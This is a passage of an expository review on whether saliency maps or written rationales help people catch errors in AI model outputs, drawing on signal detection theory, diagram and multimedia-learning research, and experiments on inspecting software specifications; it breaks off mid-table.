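# Whether visual or textual explanations help people detect errors in model behaviour

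## What it means to detect a model's error from an explanation

Machine-learning models classify medical scans, check factual claims, price used cars and answer questions, and a person often has to decide whether to accept the output. Systems often show that person an explanation, usually in one of two forms. A *saliency map* is a picture or highlighting that marks the parts of the input that, according to some method, most influenced the output. A *written rationale* is an account in ordinary sentences of why the model gave its output, such as the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests such explanations, hope that people who see a model's reasons will notice when the model is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around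 the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and analyses that oversight as a problem of detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

Suppose an image classifier receives a photograph of a whitewashed church on a headland and returns the label "lighthouse". The reviewer sees the photograph, the label and a saliency map, which shows a red patch over the church tower. Müller (2024) points out in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that such maps show where a model is attending but not what it does with the information. To detect the error, the reviewer still has to notice that the tower has a belfry and no lamp. The red patch may help by drawing the eye to the tower, but it may also reassure the reviewer that the label is right, because a tower is where one would expect to find evidence of a lighthouse.

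The explanation could instead be a written rationale in place of the map, such as "The image shows a tall white tower on a rocky coast, with a lantern room at the top." The reviewer can check each claim against the photograph, which shows the tower and the coast but no lantern room, and so can catch the false claim. But if the rationale had stopped at "rocky coast", every word would be true of the photograph and the label would still be wrong.

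### Three kinds of error

The wrong label is a *wrong output*, and finding it means judging one item correctly.

The lantern room is an example of a *wrong statement in the explanation*. Such statements can accompany right or wrong outputs, and they are not always false descriptions of the input. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce rationales for deliberately wrong answers to logic and pattern puzzles, and two coders examined 60 of them for errors. In 30, the evidence was valid but the conclusion did not follow from it. In 26, some of the evidence was false or invented, and 10 left out a constraint that mattered. Someone who compares each sentence with the input will catch invented evidence, but a bad inference between two true sentences or an omission is easier to miss.

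A *systematic fault* is visible only across many outputs. Suppose the classifier responds mainly to coastline. It will still label most photographs of lighthouses correctly, since most lighthouses stand by the sea, so a reviewer who judges those outputs one at a time will see no problem. The reviewer notices the fault only after going through fifty saliency maps and repeatedly finding the red patch on the water. Müller's review of saliency-map experiments distinguishes image-focused tasks, in which people classify the image with the model's help, from AI-focused tasks, in which they judge the model itself, for instance by predicting its accuracy or detecting its biases. Success at one kind of task is weak evidence of success at the other.

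### Faithfulness, plausibility and truth

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. If the classifier really responds to coastline, a rationale that cites the tower is plausible but unfaithful, whereas a faithful map would highlight the waves and look absurd enough to make a reviewer suspicious.

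An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, which will tend to produce convincing reasons that may not be the model's own. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies what it explains and so departs from it somewhere. Nor does a plausible explanation indicate that the output is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing in support of the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct.

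Neither property determines whether an explanation is true of the input. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing faithfulness with giving sound arguments for the task, and Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, measured factual correctness separately. They gave 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays with a finding suggested by an AI model, and three expert radiologists rated, from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The ratings did not simply follow the model's accuracy. In one case the model wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung), but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and the explanations led participants to agree with the wrong finding. In another it wrongly suggested atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), with explanations so poor that they helped clinicians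 see the mistake. But when the model correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) and explained it badly, participants did worse than with no explanation.

True observations are often compatible with several labels, which helps explain the haemorrhage case. A shadow on an X-ray can be exactly where the explanation places it and still come from a different disease, just as a white tower by the sea can belong to a church rather than a lighthouse. A reviewer who has verified the explanation may therefore feel that they have verified the output when they have not.

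An explanation can help people detect errors without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, though the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists *utility*, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility, and error detection falls under utility.

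People seem more likely to detect a mistake when the explanation displays it openly. In a maze task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), some participants saw an explanation that turned blue wherever the AI's route went through a wall. The more conspicuous the explanation made the mistake, the less often people accepted the wrong answer. The groups that saw the most and least revealing explanations had only 15 and 16 people, but the direction of the effect is unsurprising. When a classifier mistakes a church for a lighthouse, there is seldom evidence as obvious as a route through a wall.

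### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer can only accept or reject a model's output. Rejecting a wrong output is a *hit*, and accepting one is a *miss*. Rejecting a right output is a *false alarm*, and accepting one is correct. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right outputs they reject.

*Over-reliance* means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, so its rate is one minus the hit rate. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the output when it is right, so its rate is the false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues call these two rates over-trust and under-trust. They add a stricter measure, error correction, which counts only the cases where a person rejects the wrong answer and then chooses the right one. In a puzzle with seven possible answers, a person can reject the wrong answer without finding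 the right one.

The hit rate for detecting errors is the share of wrong advice that people override. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. In the group that saw only the AI's overall verdict, people overrode wrong advice in 10.9% of all decisions, which gives a hit rate of 43.8% when only the decisions with wrong advice are counted.

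Two further measures concern how the reviewer reached a decision. *Error localisation* is whether the reviewer can point to the place where the explanation or the reasoning goes wrong. It helps rule out lucky rejections, since a reviewer might reject "lighthouse" only because the photograph looks blurry. *Time per item* is how long the review takes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), people solving word puzzles took 28.9 seconds on average with only an AI recommendation and 48.5 seconds with tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy. A short time is ambiguous on its own, because the reviewer may have found the fault quickly or may not have looked for it. Some designs also set a minimum time, such as the car-price interface, which held participants on each listing for at least 20 seconds.

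### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can raise the hit rate by objecting more often, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to object from the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. It assumes that every output raises some doubt in the reviewer, and that wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, though the distributions of doubt for right and wrong outputs overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold of doubt, called the criterion, and rejects any output that exceeds it.

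*Sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. *Response bias* is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. If a hit is the rejection of a wrong output, a reviewer with a negative c rejects outputs readily, while one with a positive c rarely does. The sign of c needs checking in each paper, because some authors drop the minus sign and others count acceptance of the AI's advice as the "yes" response.

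Two reviewers check 100 model outputs, 30 of which are wrong. Reviewer A flags 27 of the wrong outputs and 35 of the right ones, while Reviewer B flags 15 wrong outputs and 7 right ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 27/30 = 0.90 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 35/70 = 0.50 | 7/70 = 0.10 |
| Over-reliance | 10% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 78% |
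| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 |

B is 16 points more accurate than A, but the two are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. B's advantage comes entirely from the *base rate*, the share of the reviewed outputs that are wrong. Most of these outputs are right, which favors a reviewer who is reluctant to object. If 50 of the hundred outputs were wrong and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, both reviewers would score 70%. If 70 were wrong, A would score 78% and B 62%. At the original base rate, a third reviewer who accepts everything without looking would score 70%, which is higher than A's score.

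Which reviewer is preferable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A misses 3 wrong outputs and B misses 15, which matters a great deal if the misses are tumours. But A objects so often that, if only 5% of outputs were wrong, only about 9% of A's objections would be correct, and colleagues might start to ignore them.

### Why accuracy alone cannot show that an explanation helps

Suppose that reviewer A first works without explanations, then receives persuasive rationales and starts to perform like reviewer B. The reviewer has learned nothing about spotting errors and now lets through five times as many. But accuracy rises from 62% to 78%, so researchers who reported only accuracy would count the rationales as a success.

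In the car-price experiment, the 240 participants made the right decision about 3 percentage points more often when the AI's advice came with a written explanation. They followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Applying the formulas to these pooled rates gives a d′ of roughly 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, so people could barely tell good advice from bad in either case. Average accuracy ranged from 62% to 67% across the four versions of the interface, while a participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. Mishra and colleagues also conclude from their own tests that explanations made people follow a mostly correct AI more often without making its errors easier to detect.

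The gain in accuracy was still real. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking with signal detection theory, finds that being inclined to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when the person is more accurate. When the two are about equally accurate, it is best to lean neither way. So an explanation that makes people more inclined to accept advice could raise accuracy with a strong model and lower it with a weak one, without changing people's ability to detect errors.

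Bias can also change without a detectable change in accuracy. Benk and Miller's 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and neither accuracy nor d′ differed detectably between the groups. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold c was 0.19 lower for those who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation with cues about uncertainty. This shift changed which mistakes people made, but it doesn't directly measure their willingness to overrule the AI, because "yes" meant that the theme was present and c therefore reflected how much evidence they required for the theme.

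The distinction between sensitivity and response bias affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov describe quality-control inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, and the remedies based on this diagnosis would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead.

To measure d′, an experiment has to include right outputs as well as wrong ones. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one of the two a surprisingly common mistake. A study makes this mistake if it counts only how many planted errors people catch. Even with both kinds of output, d′ is free of response bias only if both distributions of doubt are normal and equally wide. Researchers can test this assumption with graded confidence ratings, but not with simple accept-or-reject decisions. d′ also cannot be calculated when the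 hit or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. That happens easily when each person sees few wrong outputs, as in the car-price study, where each saw four. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and right outputs, so that four hits out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90.

Ratings of helpfulness do not measure error detection, because a reviewer who misses an error does not know it and can sincerely report that the explanation helped. Kayser and colleagues asked participants how useful each explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right, and scored their decisions separately, since people may prefer a type of explanation that misleads them. Müller's review excluded ratings and counted only performance, because the two can diverge systematically. They diverged in Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which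 204 people saw a model's reasoning either as text or as a graph. The graph reduced over-reliance on verbal puzzles but made people worse at judging the model's answers on visual puzzles. On both kinds of puzzle, participants were more satisfied with the format with which they performed worse.

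## How reading a diagram differs from reading text

Wang and colleagues' mixed results suggest that the value of a format depends on what the reader has to do with it. Psychologists were studying this dependence long before language models were asked to explain themselves, and their theories give reasons to expect that a diagram will make some faults easier to notice and others harder.

### Same information, different effort

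Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two senses in which a diagram and a text can be equivalent. They are *informationally equivalent* if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a reader can see the highest point on the graph at a glance but has to read down a column to find it in the table.

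A saliency map and a written rationale differ in content as well as in form, which limits what experiments comparing them can show. For example, no one could infer "there is a lantern room at the top" from a red patch on a tower. If reviewers do better with the rationale, the extra content may be the reason. A reasoning graph and a written version of the same reasoning can come much closer to containing the same information.

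Larkin and Simon define a text as a representation whose elements form a single sequence, and a diagram as one whose elements each have a location in a plane. Reading either involves three processes. *Search* finds the elements needed for the next step, *recognition* matches them to a rule the reader knows, and *inference* applies the rule to produce something new.

One of Larkin and Simon's examples is a pulley problem. A weight of 1 hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the right end of the rope helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then down and under pulley C, and ends at the ceiling. Pulley B also hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C helps hold up the second weight. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, and nothing moves. The task is to find how heavy the second weight is. Everyone Larkin and Simon watched drew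 a sketch.

A rope has the same tension all along its length, so the rope over pulley A pulls with a force of 1 on each side. The rope that holds up pulley A must therefore carry 1 + 1 = 2 in each of its three segments. Two of those segments pull pulley C upwards, so pulley C can support 2 + 2 = 4. The second weight hangs from both the first rope and pulley C, so it weighs 1 + 4 = 5.

Larkin and Simon broke this solution into seven inferences and counted how many statements a simple simulated reader would examine. Starting from a list of 25 statements, the reader made 138 examinations. With a diagram, the reader has access to everything at one location and can move to an adjoining one, so there is almost nothing to search. The reader can make a false start at three of the seven steps, but each fails immediately. The inferences are the same in both cases, so the saving comes almost entirely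 from reduced search.

Two of the seven steps account for 56 of the 138 examinations. In these steps, the reader has to confirm that a weight hangs from *no other* rope, which requires checking the whole list. In the diagram, any other rope would be visible at the weight. Similarly, a reviewer checking a textual explanation for omissions has to read all of it to confirm that it never mentions something.

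Recognition matters more in Larkin and Simon's geometry example. The text describes two lines that cross a pair of parallel lines, and the task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent, but the text doesn't mention the angles needed for the proof. Larkin and Simon's program started with 15 elements and had to add 78 more, such as points, segments and angles, before it could apply the rules of geometry. It then added only 10 by applying those rules. Larkin and Simon assume that someone looking at a drawing sees the 78 elements with almost no effort.

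A diagram also lets people do some of the checking by eye. When a train car is speeding up to the right, a skilled physicist draws the rightward force as the longer arrow and can then see at a glance whether the drawing agrees with the motion.

All these counts come from a model of reading, not from measurements of people, and the model assumes a reader who knows how to use the diagram. Larkin and Simon stress this condition. A chess expert sees an open file, a line of vacant squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Physics students who have never learned to draw inferences from diagrams find them largely useless. So a reviewer new to reasoning graphs may get none of the benefit that the counts suggest.

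### A small example of checking

Suppose a company's planning manual contains twelve sentences in no particular order, each stating that one document depends on another. Five of them form a circle:

- The budget depends on the sales forecast.
- The sales forecast depends on the staffing plan.
- The staffing plan depends on the office lease.
- The office lease depends on the bank loan.
- The bank loan depends on the budget.

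These documents depend on each other in a loop, so none of them can be finished first, and the reviewer's job is to notice this. In the text version, the reviewer starts with the budget and looks for the sentence that says what it depends on, then for the sentence about the sales forecast, and so on. If the twelve sentences are in random order and the reviewer scans from the top each time, finding the right one takes (1 + 12)/2 = 6.5 sentence readings on average, so following five links takes an average of 5 × 6.5 = 32.5. Crossing out each sentence after use would cut that total to 27.5. In a diagram with an arrow for each dependency, the reviewer gets back to the budget by following five arrows.

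The advantage depends heavily on the order of the sentences. If the manual listed the five sentences in the order above, each would lead straight to the next, and the text would also need only five readings. Written reasoning usually comes in some sensible order, so a graph should help most where a step relies on something from much earlier. The count also leaves out how long each step takes, and following an arrow through a tangle of others can easily take longer than reading a short sentence.

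A diagram can also create a false alarm. Suppose the manual says that the bank loan depends on the budget only if the loan exceeds £100,000, and whoever drew the diagram left out the condition. The reader sees a circle and objects to it, although there is no circle for smaller loans.

A diagram can hide a real fault. For example, "The staffing plan depends on some of the office leases" is a bad sentence for a planning manual because it doesn't say which leases. A careful reader may notice the word "some", but an arrow from "staffing plan" to "office leases" looks definite, and a reviewer who sees only the arrow can't find the fault.

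Scaife and Rogers (1996), in *External cognition*, use the term *graphical constraining* for the way the relations between the parts of a diagram limit how a reader can interpret it. Having fewer interpretations to consider makes reasoning easier. But an arrow is either there or not, so anyone who turns a vague sentence into a diagram has to settle a question that the sentence left open. Labels can restore conditions and qualifications, but they put text back into the diagram.

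### Working memory and the two channels

A human reader who follows the circle through the manual also has to remember where it started. The psychologist John Sweller's *cognitive load theory* starts from the premise that people can hold only a few elements in working memory at once. *Intrinsic load* comes from the material itself and grows with the number of elements a person has to relate to one another. In *Multimedia Design for Learning*, Noetel, Griffith and colleagues (2022) contrast learning foreign flags, which a student can take one at a time, with learning how the lymphatic system works, which requires relating the spleen, thymus, bone marrow and lymph nodes. Knowledge reduces intrinsic load, because an expert can treat several of a beginner's elements as one. *Extraneous load* comes from the presentation, for example from a legend that makes the reader look back and forth between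 it and the picture.

A bad layout should do the most damage in tasks with a high intrinsic load, such as checking whether a conclusion follows from five earlier statements, because it uses up capacity that the reader needs for the argument. It should do less damage in tasks with a low intrinsic load, such as checking whether a photograph contains a lantern room.

Richard Mayer's *cognitive theory of multimedia learning* describes how words and pictures share this capacity. Mayer (2024) sets out its three assumptions in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning*. People have two channels, one for auditory and verbal material and one for visual and pictorial material. Each channel can process only a few pieces of information at a time. To understand the material, people must actively *select* the relevant words and images, *organise* them into a verbal model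 and a pictorial model, and *integrate* the two models with each other and with what they already know.

Integrating should matter most to a reviewer, since this process connects the sentence about a lantern room with a picture that lacks one. But a reviewer can integrate only what they have looked at, and a written rationale competes with the picture for visual attention in a way that a spoken one would not. Noetel and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which learners who had both text and images on screen favoured the text, looked less at the images and learned less as a result. A rationale beside an X-ray might similarly draw a clinician's attention away from the image.

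### Effects of layout, cues and irrelevant pictures

Researchers have tested these theories in many experiments, typically by giving two groups the same lesson in different designs and comparing their test scores. The usual measure is Hedges's *g*, the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Noetel and colleagues combined 29 systematic reviews covering 1,189 studies and found an average *g* of 0.38 in favour of designs that follow the recommended principles. With an effect of that size, the average learner in the better-designed lesson would outscore about 65% of the other group.

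The scores mostly come from tests of *retention*, meaning how much people remember, and *transfer*, meaning whether they can apply what they learned to new problems. They do not come from tests of whether anyone noticed a mistake in the lesson. Three of the principles nevertheless concern things that an interface for reviewing model outputs has to get right:

| Design principle | Average *g* in Noetel and colleagues | Effect size in Mayer's own research |
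|---|---|---|
| Put words next to the part of the picture they describe | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Add cues that direct attention to the important material | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Leave out interesting but irrelevant material | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Mayer's three figures are all larger, and they come from experiments by him and his collaborators. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* pools that research more systematically, covering 181 studies, and finds a smaller overall effect (*g* = 0.37). Effects declined slightly over the years and varied considerably between principles, but gains were large and consistent for text with diagrams.

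*Split attention* occurs when a reader has to look back and forth between a picture and the words that explain it. The remedy, *spatial contiguity*, is to place the words beside the parts they describe. In one of the reviews that Noetel and colleagues summarise, contiguity had an effect size of 0.78 for complex material and 0.28 for simple material, as cognitive load theory predicts.

Newer experiments have given the split-attention effect less support. Zhang, de Koning and Paas (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, had 146 students study a text and picture about the kidney's nephron. Some saw the text integrated into the picture and others saw the two apart, on either a large or a small display. Neither layout nor size had a detectable effect on retention, comprehension or the extraneous load students reported. Zhang and colleagues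 list several other recent failures to replicate the effect. One is an experiment with realistic learning materials in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, a paper that tested whether distance on the page itself causes the effect.

Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, accept that two meta-analyses support the principle but find it unclear why it holds. According to Zhang and colleagues, most studies that measured cognitive load could not confirm that separated layouts impose more extraneous load. Split attention seems to do harm mainly when the material is complex, when neither the words nor the picture makes sense alone, and when the reader has little expertise or working-memory capacity. Placing each sentence of a rationale beside the image region it describes is still sensible, but an experienced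 radiologist may gain little from it.

*Signalling* means adding cues such as arrows or highlighting. Learners given these cues look more at the relevant parts of a lesson (*g* = 0.39) and learn more from it. One review found a benefit only for people with little prior knowledge of the subject, but a larger review also found one for people who already knew it.

A saliency map resembles the signals teachers use to highlight what matters for the subject, but it highlights what influenced the model. When the model is wrong, these may be different places. In the photograph of the church, a red patch over the waves would draw the eye away from the belfry, which is the evidence of the error.

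Theorists have disagreed about whether *redundancy*, presenting the same words in both speech and print, helps people learn. Cognitive load theory implies that the duplicate wastes mental capacity, while the idea of two channels suggests that print could help people who missed something in the speech. Noetel and colleagues report a small overall benefit (*g* = 0.15), which came from adding written words to speech (0.29). Adding speech to written words made no difference (−0.04). Mayer's redundancy principle is about fast lessons that already combine graphics and narration, in which he finds that captions do not improve learning. These results all involve speech, so they are only weak evidence about a written rationale that repeats what a map shows. Repetition may even help a reviewer, who can check whether the two versions of a claim contradict each other.

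Irrelevant pictures usually do harm. The average benefit of removing interesting but irrelevant details was 0.33, rising to 0.43 when the details would otherwise have stayed on the screen and to 0.52 for people new to the subject. But *Effects of related decorative pictures on learning and metacognition* (Scherer, Verkühlen and Dutke, 2023) reports an exception. In its first experiment, 71 students read an article about self-control, either without pictures or with related photographs that explained nothing, such as a library and a runner in the mountains. The students with photographs did better on questions about the content. In a second experiment, with a different text, students' confidence matched the correctness of their answers more closely when they saw related photographs. The photographs did not improve transfer in either experiment, and checking an unfamiliar argument is probably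 closer to transfer than to recall. *Multimedia effects in testing*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, also finds that the effect of a picture in a test depends critically on the type of picture.

These effects may be smaller in review work than in lessons. Noetel and colleagues found that good design mattered more when the presentation set the pace, as in a lecture, than when learners set their own. A reviewer can usually reread, but loses that advantage under time pressure, when the layout may matter more.

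### Cognitive fit

Larkin and Simon's analysis and the mixed results of the learning experiments suggest that no format is better in general. *Cognitive fit* is the claim that a format helps when it matches the task. For example, a graph is good for seeing whether sales are rising, but a table is better for finding the exact figure for March. In the planning manual, the question "Is there a circle?" suits the diagram, and "Under what condition does the loan depend on the budget?" suits the sentences.

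Scaife and Rogers similarly argue that the value of a graphic depends on the type of task, the subject and the reader's experience with that kind of graphic, and that intuition is a poor guide to it. They also show that one notation can suit a task better than another even when neither is a picture. People used to the decimal system find multiplication much harder with Roman numerals than with Arabic ones, even though both represent the same numbers.

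The weakness of cognitive fit is that researchers can invoke it after the fact. If a graph helps with verbal puzzles but not visual ones, they can say it fitted the verbal puzzles, but they could have found a reason for the opposite result too. Cognitive fit predicts a result only if researchers specify in advance what the task requires, for example by counting search steps, as Larkin and Simon did.

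### Predictions about detection and speed

Learning from a lesson and checking an explanation are different tasks. A student can normally trust the lesson, so a design succeeds if it helps the student build a coherent understanding. A reviewer has to consider that the explanation may be wrong. A fluent but false rationale may also be easy to select, organise and integrate, so a design that makes an explanation easier to absorb does not necessarily help people question it.

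Problem-solving experiments are somewhat closer to review, because people work on a question with the material in front of them. *Multimedia effect in problem solving*, a meta-analysis of 38,987 people, most of them from one very large sample, examined pictures that illustrate a problem or replace part of its text. The pictures made answers more accurate (*g* = 0.32) and people more certain of them (*g* = 0.74), but had no significant effect on response time.

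With those cautions, the theories do imply some fairly specific predictions:

- **Faults in the links between statements.** A diagram should raise the hit rate and shorten the search for circles, contradictions between distant statements and conclusions with nothing to support them. The gain should grow with the number of statements and with the distance between related sentences in the text, and should be small when the text is short and well ordered.
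- **Faults inside a statement.** Text should do better for missing conditions, vague quantities and false descriptions. If the diagram has dropped the wording that contains the fault, more time with it will not help.
- **Omissions.** A diagram should help when the omission leaves a visible gap, such as a conclusion with no arrow leading to it. It should not help when a whole consideration is absent from both versions.
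- **Highlighting.** Reviewers should find a fault faster when it lies in a highlighted region and should miss more faults elsewhere.
- **Experience.** People who don't know the conventions of a diagram should gain little from it, and may be slower.

Experiments in which people search for defects in software specifications put several of these predictions to a direct test.

The predictions about speed are less certain than those about detection. The problem-solving experiments found no significant time saving, even though fewer search steps should take less time. People may use the time they save for further checks, or reading a diagram may take about as long as reading the sentences it replaces.

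These theories deal with how easily readers can find and combine information, which is relevant to sensitivity. They don't predict how a format will affect response bias, or how much doubt a reader needs before objecting. The result on certainty is concerning because pictures raised certainty more than twice as much as they raised accuracy. Readers can also be overconfident about how well they have understood an illustrated text. If that extra certainty carries over to judgements about a model's output, a picture could make reviewers more likely to accept the output whether it is right or wrong.

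## Experiments on finding defects in diagrams and written specifications

A requirements specification is a document listing what a system should do, usually written before programmers build it. Many teams then hold an *inspection*, in which reviewers read the document systematically and report its defects. Inspecting a specification is much like reviewing a model's explanation, since in either task a reviewer can miss an error or object to something correct. Researchers can plant defects in a specification and count how many people find with and without diagrams, so these experiments test error detection more directly than the experiments on learning do.

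In Michael Fagan's inspection process, the best known, each inspector reads the document alone before the group meets. Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026) write in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* that these meetings are often used to remove false reports rather than to find new defects. They cite estimates that inspections catch between 50% and 90% of defects. In the experiments on inspection, people read alone and catch fewer defects.

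Most of the diagrams come from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard family of diagrams for designing software. A class diagram shows the kinds of thing in a system as boxes, with lines for the relations between them. A use case diagram shows what each type of user can do. A sequence diagram shows which messages the parties send each other, and in what order. Each party has a vertical line, and messages are arrows between the lines, with the earliest at the top.

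In a sequence diagram of a cash machine, the arrows might show, from top to bottom, the customer's request to the machine, the machine's query to the bank, the bank's approval, and the delivery of the cash. If the cash arrow were above the approval arrow, a reader could see that the machine pays out before it has permission. But a sequence diagram normally shows only one course of events, so it will look complete even if nobody has drawn what happens when the bank doesn't reply.

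### A sequence diagram beside the text

Broccia and colleagues tested whether a sequence diagram helps inspectors who also have the full text. The participants were 38 master's students in software engineering in Madrid. The study used a crossover design, in which every student worked under both conditions, a week apart. One group started with text alone and the other with text plus a diagram. Everyone inspected a specification for the video game Arkanoid on the first day and one for Snake on the second.

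The students had a checklist of 15 quality criteria, and the researchers had planted violations of these criteria. One example is a requirement that a system calculate the "optimal" route and display it "quickly" using "the available data". The requirement is ambiguous because nobody has defined "optimal" or "quickly", and incomplete because it doesn't list the data the calculation needs. Students had to write down where each violation was and why it was a violation. If they named the right place but gave an unrelated reason, the researchers counted the answer as a false report.

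The main measure was the *F1 score*, which combines recall (the hit rate) with precision (the share of a person's reports that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The mean F1 was 0.471 with text alone and 0.457 with text plus the diagram. The gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the diagram made almost no difference on average.

An F1 score can't show whether the diagram changed the number of false reports. An inspector with precision and recall of 0.47 has the same F1 score, 0.47, as one with precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.33, but more than half of the first inspector's reports are false, compared with a fifth of the second's. F1 also leaves out correct decisions not to object, so it can't be converted into d′.

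The lack of benefit is roughly what one would expect from the checklist. Most of its criteria concern faults inside a statement, such as vague terms and missing inputs, which diagrams are not expected to make easier to find. A few concern relations between statements, such as whether two requirements conflict or whether any function uses another's output. A diagram might have helped with those, but a single score covered the whole checklist, so any such benefit could not be seen separately. Broccia and colleagues also designed the two versions to have equivalent content, so the diagram gave students more to read but no new information.

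### Working memory and mental rotation

An average near zero could hide a benefit for some people and a harm for others. Before the inspections, the students took two tests. In the mental rotation test, they saw a three-dimensional object and had to pick which two of four pictures showed it rotated. In the working memory test, they memorised between two and five numbers while judging whether equations were correct. Both scores ran from 0 to 1.

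Broccia and colleagues found a three-way interaction in which the diagram's effect depended on the combination of a student's working memory and mental rotation ability (p = 0.077). This met the significance threshold of 0.1, which they had chosen because the study was small and exploratory, but would not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. They interpret the result to mean that the diagram hurt detection among students who were good at both tests, probably by overloading them, but they did not measure overload.

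The published coefficients give a better idea of the size of the effect. If R is the rotation score and W the working memory score, the predicted change in F1 from adding the diagram is

−3.75 + 4.017R + 5.17W − 5.537RW

At least half of the students had a perfect rotation score (R = 1), which reduces the formula to 0.267 − 0.367W. It predicts a gain of about 0.10 for a student with the lowest memory score in the sample, 0.451, and a loss of about 0.10 for one with a perfect memory score. A diagram could plausibly help people with less working memory, since they have more to gain from not having to hold the text in mind. But the mean rotation score was 0.957, so there were few low scorers from whom to estimate how rotation ability changes the effect. Broccia and colleagues describe this lack of variation as a critical limitation.

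The result for justifications was the opposite. Two of the researchers rated how well students explained the violations they had correctly found, on a scale that effectively ran from 1 to 4. The averages were almost identical, 3.74 with text and 3.75 with the diagram, but the three-way interaction was positive (p = 0.0013). Broccia and colleagues conclude that students strong in both abilities justified their findings better with the diagram.

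That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the coefficients. For a student with perfect scores on both tests, they sum to 34.13 − 33.52 − 47.96 + 47.34 = −0.01, or no change. The positive interaction means only that a high rotation score cancels out a loss the model predicts for students with good memories and low rotation scores. For a student with a perfect memory score and the lowest rotation score in the sample, 0.775, the predicted loss is about 3.1 points, more than the scale allows. The model also treats each student's two scores as if they came from different people, which is another reason not to use it to choose anyone's interface.

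In *Examining the Effects of Layout and Working Memory on UML Class Diagram Defect Identification*, Sharif, Park and colleagues also found little support for selecting inspectors by ability. They had 89 students compare class diagrams with about two pages of written requirements. One diagram layout grouped related classes into clusters, and the other arranged the boxes neatly with few crossing lines. Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the layouts. Memory for letters and numbers correlated with accuracy, but only with the clustered layout for one software system and only with the other layout for the second. If memory mattered because one layout was harder to read, the correlation should have appeared with the same layout both times.

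### Fewer reports, and fewer false ones

Two other experiments counted correct and incorrect reports separately. Albayrak (2009), in *An Experiment to Observe the Impact of UML Diagrams*, gave 35 final-year students two specifications each, one with use case and class diagrams and one without. The numbered requirements were the same in both versions, but the diagrams replaced a written explanation that came before the requirements, so the version with diagrams had less text.

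| Average per inspector | Without diagrams | With diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Defects reported | 9.54 | 7.77 |
| Planted defects found | 1.66 | 2.17 |
| Other reports | 7.88 | 5.60 |
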